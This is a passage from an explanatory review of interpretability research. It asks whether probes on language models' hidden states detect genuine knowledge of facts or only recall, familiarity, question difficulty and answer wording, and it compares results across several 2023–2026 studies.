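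Gekhman and colleagues use "internal knowledge" for what the probe finds and "external knowledge" for what the output probabilities or P(True) reveal. Internal knowledge was higher in all three models, by 40% on average relative to the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Others have since found much of this hidden knowledge in the output probabilities too.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 1%. In these cases the probe cannot simply be tracking how likely the model is to produce an answer. The ranking also has some practical value. With greedy decoding the models got 21.2% of the questions right, and choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would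 have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

Gekhman and colleagues reduced the role of luck partly through their choice of questions. They asked only about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because these questions have many possible answers. They left out capitals and professions, where a model can do reasonably well by naming a common one.

If a researcher labels a model's ordinary answers as right or wrong, most of the right ones belong to questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones to questions it doesn't. A probe could learn to tell these two kinds of question apart without learning to tell whether an answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. This assumes that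 a model usually knows the fact when it answers correctly. Lucky guesses undermine that assumption in general, but it is reasonable for questions about spouses and authors. They did not test whether a probe trained on ordinary answers would have done worse.

Neither choice removes shortcuts altogether. The researchers excluded questions that contained the reference answer, but they kept the Volvo question because it contains "Volvo" and not the full reference answer, "Volvo Buses". A model that had stored nothing about the bus could therefore still favour Volvo over BMW. The form of the answers might also have helped the probe. The right answers in the training data matched the reference exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling that makes unlikely words more common. A right answer that the researchers added by hand was also in the reference form, so a probe that had learned to score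 cleanly written names highly would have favoured it.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a different kind of hidden knowledge. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a statement was valid, although the right answer was "no" half the time. Its answers alone would suggest that it knew nothing about validity, but a probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964. Part of that came from the wording of the statements, since a probe without the premises still scored 0.817. The rest is hard to explain unless the model had computed something about validity that its answers did not show.

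### Reasoning models and their intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach the right answer partway through a long chain of thought and then keep checking it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a model's hidden states show when an intermediate answer is correct. They split the reasoning wherever words such as "wait" and "double-check" marked a change of course, and had another model grade the answer in each segment. They then trained a small classifier on the hidden state at the end of each segment.

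The AUROC was mostly above 0.7 on new problems of the same kind. For a model based on Llama 8B, classifiers also transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.80 one way and 0.83 the other. They transferred less well from mathematics to logic puzzles, at 0.56 and 0.63, but even a classifier trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67. Classifiers could partly predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it, and their predictions improved as the answer approached.

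When Zhang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the classifier's score passed 0.85, it wrote about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. So the model had kept writing after its hidden states already showed that the answer was probably right. The signal in the hidden states was much weaker in a similar model without training in long reasoning.

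When a model works out an answer, "knowing" it is closer to having checked it successfully than to having stored a fact. It is also harder to tell what the classifier adds to the text, because a careful reader can see that a result is probably right once the model has reached it by two methods. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined an earlier point, 48 tokens into the reasoning, in the 412 cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. Hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. The estimate is imprecise because only 45 of the answers were wrong, and a better analysis of the visible text predicted correctness about as well across questions. However, the hidden states still carried a signal that distinguished two answers to the same question.

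### Why shortcuts can transfer too

Transfer rules out some explanations. If the trivia direction had only captured which trivia topics a model is good at, it would not have transferred to questions about birth years or simple sums. Whatever it responds to must be present in all of those datasets and correlate with right answers in each.

But a shortcut can also work across different sets of questions. Suppose the direction responds to how clearly one answer stands out from the alternatives inside the model. "Sweden" might stand out for Lindgren because the model has stored her birthplace, or because her name looks Swedish. "United Kingdom" might likewise stand out for Hungerford because of a stored fact or the look of the name. A probe that learned from trivia to give high scores when one answer stands out would also do well on cities, and its AUROC would not show how many of the right answers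 came from names. It would give the same high score to a false answer that stood out as clearly, the kind of case Cheang and colleagues emphasise.

Familiarity could have the same effect. A model has usually stored more facts about a famous person than about an obscure one, and it also has more to infer from, such as the person's nationality, period and colleagues. A probe that detected only how familiar the subject was would therefore predict success whether the model recalled the answer or inferred it. It would also predict abstention, since the models that Ferrando and colleagues studied tend to refuse when they don't recognise a name.

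To tell whether a probe detects knowledge or only correctness, researchers would need to know how the model reached each right answer, and the transfer and abstention results don't show this. The training text is one source of evidence, but *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of what models know, whether they use outputs or hidden states, rarely check it. If the text never mentioned where Lindgren was born, a model that answers "Sweden" cannot be recalling that fact.

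## The view that they read recall, true or not

A model can also retrieve a strong association and get the answer wrong. Cheang and colleagues use Barack Obama as their example. Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text, so a model learns to link them. The link gives the right answer to some questions about him, but the wrong one to "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where the answer is Honolulu. (For the right answer, the paper uses the city where he studied. He actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago, so the example is itself close to the error it illustrates.)

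If the model produces "Chicago" by the same internal process when it is right and when it is wrong, a probe has little basis for telling the two cases apart. Cheang and colleagues call the wrong answer an associated hallucination (an associated error, for short). They contrast it with an unassociated hallucination, or unassociated error, such as "Tokyo", which does not come from anything the model has stored about Obama. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations with the subject, and much less whether the answer is true.

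### How a model retrieves a fact

The thesis builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which traced about 1,200 right answers in each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Each layer of these models combines attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, with a feed-forward network, which processes each token's hidden state separately.

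When a language model processes the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the feed-forward networks in the early layers add facts about the company to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Attention then brings the relation, "is owned by", to the final token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention uses that relation to extract "Apple" from the hidden state at the company's name.

Part of the evidence is that when Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to the subject's tokens in a band of middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. The account doesn't cover every case, since in GPT-2 they could see attention extracting the answer in only about 68% of them. They also studied only right answers, which left open whether a model produces wrong answers the same way.

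### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 prompts from the public database Wikidata, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is", and ran them through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Every prompt is about someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name. They also left out places, where a city and a country might both be right, so the question about Obama's birthplace is only an illustration.

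They first graded the answers, by matching names and dates automatically and using another language model to judge the rest. They then blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. If $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ the distribution with the subject blocked and $M$ the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

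$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions share no possible tokens. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" 90% and "Tokyo" 10%. If blocking the subject changes these to 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.05. If blocking swaps the two probabilities, it is about 0.53.

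The cut-off is the average divergence of all the right answers, which Cheang and colleagues assume depend on the subject. Wrong answers with a divergence above the cut-off count as associated, and the other wrong answers count as unassociated. The right answers go into one group, whatever their divergence.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
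| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one in six of Llama's errors is associated, and these errors are mostly about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. They found that 94% of Llama's answers about the least popular subjects were unassociated errors. Associated errors made up only 1% of its answers about those subjects, compared with 14% for the most popular. We would expect this, because a model must store a good deal about someone before it can have a strong but misleading association.

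### How well probes detect each kind of error

For each kind of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each, repeating this with five random selections. They also tried two simpler signals, the answer's probability and the subject's page views. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
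|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the end of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the final token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal detects unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Page views require no access to the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, so much of what makes those errors detectable is the subject's obscurity. Checking whether several sampled answers agree gives an AUROC of about 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

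In practice, unassociated errors were easier to detect than associated ones. At the strictest threshold Cheang and colleagues tried, the final-token probe for Llama caught 84% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 4% of right answers. The probe for associated errors caught 43% and wrongly flagged 23% of right answers.

A single overall AUROC can hide this weakness because it averages the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each is. With Llama's mix of errors, a probe that scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. The probe would look like a good detector of truth, but it would do worse on questions about famous people, where associated errors are more common.

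Cheang and colleagues found the same split when they trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. They replaced 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and kept 1,000 right answers unchanged. The trained model refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse when it had made an associated error than when it had been right. Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, as the model then refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

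Their explanation is that in unassociated errors, little information about the subject reaches the final token, so prompts with the same wording produce similar hidden states there. What the model learns from some of these prompts therefore carries over to others. For associated errors, the hidden states vary with the subject, as they do for right answers.

This view could also explain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe gave a high score to Mistral's wrong birth year for A. A. Milne. If the probe responds to retrieval, Mistral only needs to have stored a lot about Milne for its answer to score highly.

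### How much the labels build in

Cheang and colleagues used attention blocking both to sort errors into associated and unassociated ones and as some of the evidence for that distinction. When they blocked attention again to compare the groups, it affected associated errors much as it did right answers, and affected unassociated errors less. The way they had sorted the errors almost guaranteed this result.

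Defenders of this view can reply that measurements not used in the labelling divide the errors in the same way. Page views are the clearest case, and the size of the hidden states at the subject's name is another. From the first layer of Llama, these states were about 4% smaller for unassociated errors than for right answers, while those for associated errors were within about 1% of those for right answers. This supports the idea that the categories reflect a real difference in how much the model has learned about the subject, but it doesn't show that associated errors and right answers come from the same process.

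Labeling errors as associated or unassociated also partly sorts them by confidence. A model with low confidence may spread its probability over many common names in much the same way with or without access to the subject, so the divergence is small. A confident prediction of one name can diverge more. Cheang and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were concentrated for right answers and associated errors, and spread out for unassociated errors. So to some extent they tested the probes on confident mistakes. This is still a fair test of whether a probe detects truth, because a probe that does should be able to catch a confident mistake.

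A less obvious problem comes from setting the cut-off at the average for right answers. Unless all the right answers have the same divergence, some must fall below it, whereas every associated error lies above it. Suppose that half the right answers fall below, about 1,750 in Llama's case, and that the other half have the same spread of divergences as the associated errors. A probe could then treat strong dependence on the subject as a sign of error. It would rank all the pairs with a below-average right answer correctly and the others at chance, for an AUROC of

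$$\frac{1}{2}\times 1 + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

without any information about truth. The best probe in the table scored only 0.69 on associated errors, so even this modest success could come from the cut-off. The same calculation applies to unassociated errors, with weak dependence as the sign of error, so some of the success on those is built in too, although 0.93 is well above 0.75. Comparing each error with a right answer of similar divergence would remove the problem.

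### Lucky answers among the right ones

For the question of knowledge, the largest gap is that Cheang and colleagues count every right answer as factual recall. This is more reasonable than it would be elsewhere, because the answers to their questions are hard to guess, but a model can still get some of them right without recalling the fact. For example, a model asked for the father of Martin Luther King Jr. can infer "Martin Luther King Sr." from the "Jr." in the question.

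If a model infers "Sweden" from the name Astrid Lindgren, blocking attention from the name would disrupt that answer just as it would disrupt a recalled one. An answer's dependence on the subject therefore doesn't show whether the model recalled the fact or used a shortcut based on the name. What Cheang and colleagues call recall is thus broader than producing an answer from a stored link to that particular fact. Saynova and colleagues built a dataset called PrISM to try to separate these routes more finely, and *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes probe signals that depend on information flowing from the question from those contained in the answer itself.

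Applying the cut-off to the right answers too would be a useful next step. It would pick out right answers that barely depend on the subject, including guesses prompted by the wording of the question. A probe should give these answers low scores if it reads dependence on the subject, but score them as highly as other right answers if it reads correctness.

Such a group would need careful handling, because a small divergence doesn't prove that the subject played no part. Geva and colleagues warn that information can pass between tokens in layers before the blocked ones. The details of retrieval may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, attention in the early layers contributes more to recall at the end of the subject's name than the feed-forward networks do, which differs from the account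 that Cheang and colleagues build on.

So a high probe score may mean that the model retrieved something about the subject, but not that it retrieved the right thing.

### Planting associations in the training data

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reach a similar conclusion without using attention blocking. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with attributes such as birth city, university and employer. To control how strongly surnames predicted these attributes, they let a person's surname determine the attribute with probability $\rho$ and otherwise chose it at random. They trained small models on half the people and kept the rest for testing.

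Some detection methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but all of them, including linear probes, got worse as $\rho$ rose. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and larger models did no better.

At $\rho = 0.9$, the surname alone gives the right attribute for at least 90% of the people the model has never read about. A model that relies on surnames would therefore get many answers right by luck, and because that luck is predictable, it would misdirect a probe.

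Wang and colleagues then tested two larger open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on short factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Detection got steadily worse as this overlap increased, and most methods were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. Overlap is only a rough measure of association, but the result suggests that the weakness isn't confined to fictional people or to the labels Cheang and colleagues used.

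### Whether the hidden states contain anything about truth

None of this rules out that hidden states contain information about truth. Cheang and colleagues conclude in one version of their paper, titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, that models encode only patterns of recall. In the version published in July 2026, they make the weaker claim that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the evidence better.

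Their probes also read the prompt before the model answers. A probe applied after the answer might do better. The association between "B58" and BMW did not mislead the one that Gekhman and colleagues trained, though a shortcut may have helped it.

It also matters whether the model has stored the right fact. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace may never have stored "Honolulu", or it may have stored it and produced "Chicago" anyway. Attention blocking does not distinguish these cases. *HACK* (2025) isolates the second case by looking for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though tests show that it has stored the right answer.

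In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to detect some of these errors. One of their questions asks for a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars, and gives Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as the choices. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The researchers suggest that the record label is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training text, and that this link outweighs the rest of the question.

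In a set of questions about scientists, neutralising single keywords shifted the model's preference between the two candidates by an average of 0.453 log-probability per token for wrong answers and 0.500 for right ones. Both right and wrong answers therefore relied on strong associations, as Cheang and colleagues would predict.

Removing the keyword behind a wrong answer often shifted the model's preference to the right one, while removing the keyword behind a right answer tended to leave the model undecided. A detector based on this difference reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions whose facts the model knew. It needs two candidate answers to compare and several runs of the model, and it can only bring out a right answer the model has already stored.

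## The view that they read question difficulty and answer wording

Cheang and colleagues found that a subject's Wikipedia page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as probes did. Page views are public, so a correctness probe may not need information private to the model. Questions about famous people are easier for nearly every model, and a hidden state contains a lot of information about the question. If a probe uses only public features, such as topic and difficulty, another model's hidden states should predict success about as well as the model's own. After-answer probes may similarly rely on wording, because right and wrong answers are often worded differently.

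On this view, a high probe score would not distinguish answers the model knows from lucky guesses, because a question like the one about Hungerford can be easy whether or not the model has stored the fact.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They ran each question through a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts, and no access to Llama. The classifier still had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

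A classifier can predict some errors from a question's topic, since a model that is good at science and bad at history will fail more history questions. It can also learn patterns in grading mistakes. If the reference answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is only "physics", other right answers count as errors, and the classifier can learn to expect errors on questions of that type.

The format of a question can also affect a probe's score. Guesses are right more often on yes-or-no questions than on open ones, so in a dataset that mixes the two, a probe can raise its AUROC by recognising which questions are yes-or-no. When Seo and colleagues removed the yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that combine several facts, the AUROC of a probe on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

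They also split ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, so that the test topics did not appear in training:

| ParaRel | Sentence encoder | Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, familiar topics | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3 8B, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3 70B, familiar topics | 0.870 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3 70B, new topics | 0.533 | 0.687 |

On familiar topics, the encoder achieves most of the probe's score. On new topics both do worse, but only the encoder falls close to chance. So a good part of the probe's high AUROC on familiar topics came from topic information, but the probe also uses some other information.

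Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two columns as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. That interpretation is generous, because a model with billions of parameters may simply represent a question better than a tiny encoder does. It may also be possible to capture this difference without a probe. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to answer in one word, a score based only on its highest probabilities for the first token had an AUROC of 0.731 on the new topics, slightly above the probe's.

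### Using another language model instead

A second language model of similar size makes a fairer comparison than a small encoder. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on exam-style questions. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen managed 78.2%. Given the answer as well, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. The researchers attributed this to Qwen knowing more of the answers.

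The comparison on questions alone was unlikely to reveal any self-knowledge Llama had, so the tie is weak evidence that it had none. Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, and always predicting a right answer would have done just as well.

The rest of the study is more persuasive. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models to predict whether a given answer to a question was right. Its AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's answers was 0.890, compared with 0.857 when it was trained on Llama's answers alone. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a version trained on Phi's answers. In a variant that read only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learned therefore applies to language models in general.

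This shows that information about a model's success is available outside the model, but not which information a probe on the model's hidden states uses. Determining that requires comparing probes with each other.

Ashuach and colleagues made that comparison with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they trained linear in-advance probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained these probes on the model's own hidden states, on those of the other two models, and on those of an embedding model, a larger relative of the sentence encoder. They tested the probes on three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

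On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave almost no advantage. On factual questions, the difference in AUROC from the best alternative ranged from −0.012 to +0.021, and on mathematics it was never above zero. Only Gemma had a clear advantage on factual questions, but its hidden states were usually also the best alternative for predicting the other two models, so Gemma may just represent questions better.

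### Questions on which the models disagree

A probe that detects one model's knowledge could also predict another model's correctness, because models of similar size tend to know the same things. Pairs of the three models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of the questions, depending on the test set. Suppose Gemma and Llama have both stored where Astrid Lindgren was born. A signal of recall in Gemma's hidden states will then predict Llama's success too. Gemma's probe could therefore predict Llama's correctness as well as Llama's own probe does, even if both detect knowledge and not only public features.

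Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states had a statistically significant advantage in all nine factual comparisons but none in mathematics. Whether a model can solve a problem seems to depend mostly on the problem, while whether it has stored a fact depends partly on the model.

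The full test set could hide this. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. They are both right on 50, both wrong on 30, and each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong. Pairing each of one model's 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong answers gives 2,400 pairs. The models disagree on both questions in only 100 of those pairs, or about 4%. An advantage of 0.03 in ranking those 100 pairs would raise the overall AUROC by about 0.001.

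The advantage is small even where it exists. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, but that is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. The difference itself was between 0.015 and 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance, so the best alternative must have scored about

$$1 - \frac{0.034}{0.068} = 0.50$$

and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same arithmetic puts the models' own probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 in all nine comparisons. These figures average over layers, and the early layers showed no advantage at all. It became reliable from around layer 10 to 15, which fits a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. In a later comparison that used each probe's best layer, the largest advantage was 0.081. Still, nobody could use a probe this weak to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

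The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. During training, any sign that Gemma will succeed helps the probe predict that Llama will too. On the test questions, the same sign always misleads the probe, because Llama fails wherever Gemma succeeds. The advantage of a model's own probe is therefore a poor measure of how much private information the model has. It is still evidence that the model has some, because the sign could mislead the probe only if Gemma's hidden states contained information about Gemma's own success.

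For a larger model, Qwen3 32B, Ashuach and colleagues found that the model's own hidden states had an advantage on two of the three factual sets, but not on Mintaka.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the signal on factual questions comes from the names and nouns they contain. They reduced each question to those words, so that "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" would become a sentence stating only that the text discusses Astrid Lindgren. They then trained a probe on the model's activations for the reduced text to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On the three factual sets, the probe kept 54% to 75% of its performance above chance. In many cases the reduced text no longer contained what the question asked, so the probe cannot have detected whether the model had stored that particular fact. It could have responded to the subject's fame,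 which is public, or to the model's own familiarity with the name, which Ferrando and colleagues found to influence whether a model answers. On simple word problems, the probe did no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.49), presumably because the nouns in a sum about savings accounts reveal little about how hard it is.

The distinction between public and private signals does not match the distinction between luck and knowledge. Every capable model has stored that Paris is in France, so these comparisons count knowledge of that fact as public. A signal private to one model could come from a shortcut that only that model has learned. Comparing with other models does remove cues that work for all of them, such as a Swedish-looking name, but it also removes a good deal of ordinary recall.

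### How an answer looks

After-answer probes can use the answer as well as the question, but so can anyone who reads the text. Xiao and colleagues compared predictors given only the question, the question and the chosen option, or the full response. Adding the option raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the predictor trained on eight models, because a language model can judge whether an option is plausible. Adding the full response raised accuracy further. They illustrate this with the difference between answering "I believe the answer is 4" and answering "4".

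*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a case in which the visible features of the answers accounted for all of the probes' performance. Small models read a set of premises and wrote their own conclusions. The researchers predicted whether each conclusion was right from ten features of its text, covering length, format and completeness. With correctness labels from keyword matching, these features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new kinds of argument, compared with 0.856 for hidden states, and combining the two did not improve the prediction.

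The probes looked worse when the labels were better. When two language models judged the conclusions instead, the share that counted as right fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. Under this stricter standard, the ten features reached 0.947 for a model with 4 billion parameters, while the hidden states reached only 0.818. The features did well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are easy to recognise. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, also beat every probe on new kinds of argument when predictions were made before the model had written anything.

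This warning applies more to long answers from weak models than to trivia. "Sweden" and "Norway" are equally complete answers to a question about a birthplace, so a probe that separates them must be using something other than format.

### A small model that always says yes

In the same study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered 1,200 questions about validity, each with some premises and a proposed conclusion. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the others were false versions that differed by a single edit. The model said YES to every question, but a probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. The wording of the answer could not have helped the probe, because every answer was the same word.

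Because the model always answers YES, its answer is right exactly when the conclusion is valid. Its 600 right answers are right by luck, since it would have answered YES even if the conclusions were invalid, yet the probe identifies them almost perfectly. Validity can also be detected from outside the model, since a probe on the hidden states of a different model, Phi-3.5, scored 0.990 on the same items.

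The researchers then looked for the point at which the model loses this information. Just before it answers, the model computes a score for each possible token, and the margin $m$ is the score for YES minus the score for NO:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases}\text{YES} & \text{if } m > 0\\ \text{NO} & \text{if } m < 0\end{cases}$$

The margin was above zero on all 1,200 items, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, so the model never answered NO. But the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). So most of what the probe found was already in the model's output, but the threshold of zero was too low to separate valid from invalid conclusions.

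Moving the threshold corrects many of the errors. The researchers fitted a single threshold on 29 of the 30 kinds of argument, counted an answer as YES only when the margin exceeded it, and tested this rule on the remaining kind. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect for the same reason. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the ranking of the items largely unchanged.

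| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

(The largest model's own answers are worse than the middle one's mostly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.)

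In the larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin shrinks to about 0.01. Researchers should therefore compare a probe with the output scores before claiming that it has found hidden knowledge. But a misplaced threshold cannot explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues report. They compared how well different scores rank answers to the same question, and moving a threshold does not change a ranking.

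False conclusions may still simply sound less plausible. Without the premises, a probe detected negated conclusions with an AUROC of 0.933, so detecting them hardly required checking the logic. Its AUROC was only 0.592 on false conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles. Restoring the premises raised this to 0.915, which is good evidence that the hidden states reflect some checking of the logic.

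A maze task removes plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Every false position is the true end point of some other path, so the position alone doesn't show whether the answer is right, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, which it could not follow, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Without surface cues, the probe found a modest signal on the shorter paths, which the model could partly compute, and very little on the longer ones.

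### Weak baselines and strong ones

In some studies, probes clearly beat baselines that use surface features, such as prompt length for code or the words of a mathematics problem. Defenders of probes can cite these studies, but the comparisons rule out only the features included in the baselines.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* is a good example because its author later strengthened the baseline. On the first set of logic puzzles, hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted success far better than the model's token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.683 and the token probabilities 0.530. Adding six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as its length, the number of rules and the number of proof steps, raised it to 0.681, nearly level with the hidden states. Combining the hidden states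 with this stronger baseline gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero.

A defender might find a result in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* more encouraging. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, checked its answers and then gave a second answer to each question. The researchers tried to predict which of its changes to wrong answers would turn out right. Token probabilities and the model's stated confidence could not predict this (0.475 when combined), but the hidden state at the line break after the first answer could, to a limited extent (0.614). That signal is therefore not just a copy of the model's stated confidence. The signal could still reflect question difficulty, since a model should find it easier to correct a mistake about a famous subject, and the baseline included no measure of difficulty.

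### Comparing two answers to the same question

Question difficulty cannot explain how a probe tells a right answer from a wrong one if both answer the same question. Gekhman and colleagues relied on this when they had a probe rank candidate answers. On the second set of logic puzzles in *Operational Proto-Introspection*, the probe scored the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, while the strengthened baseline did so in 52%, about chance.

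So the probe was detecting something besides difficulty, but that may have been fairly superficial. In a larger set of 237 pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt reached an answer sooner, and only 52% of the time otherwise. It may have been detecting how quickly each attempt reached an answer. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe. On school word problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is too close to chance to establish anything.

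Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models write up to ten programs for each of several hundred problems, ran tests to see which programs worked, and trained probes to predict the result. The usual AUROC pools the programs from all the problems. With about 180 problems and eight programs for each, fewer than one in a hundred pairs of a working and a failing program come from the same problem. A probe that only identifies which problems are hard can therefore score very well. The table compares the pooled AUROC with the AUROC for programs written for the same problem.

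| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder 30B, pooled | Same problem | gpt-oss-20b, pooled | Same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the finished program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem does almost as well as one given the finished program. No program exists yet when the first probe is applied, so its score of 0.891 must come from how likely the model is to solve each problem. For gpt-oss, the finished program improves the probe much more, and the probe is reasonably good at telling working programs from failing ones.

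A probe that responds mainly to difficulty could still succeed on a new set of questions. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-Coder's solutions to competition problems, and it had an AUROC of 0.656 on practical programming tasks, not far below the 0.688 of a probe trained on those tasks. They attribute most of that transfer to the probe recognizing problems on which the model tends to fail. When a probe instead had to predict whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right, its AUROC fell from 0.699 on competition problems to 0.480 on practical tasks. However, the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found using trivia questions did beat predictors based on the question's text when tested on questions about cities and birth years.

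Changing the programming language also removed most of gpt-oss's advantage. A probe trained on programs in one language and tested on another had a same-problem AUROC of 0.623, down from 0.781. Much of what the probe had learned about working programs was apparently specific to the training language.

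## The view that knowing takes more than a true answer

A probe that perfectly separated working programs from failing ones would still group lucky successes with all the others. Philosophers have proposed modal conditions on knowledge to rule out the kind of case Gettier described, in which a belief is true by luck. These conditions concern what could have been true as well as what is true.

### Nozick's tracking conditions

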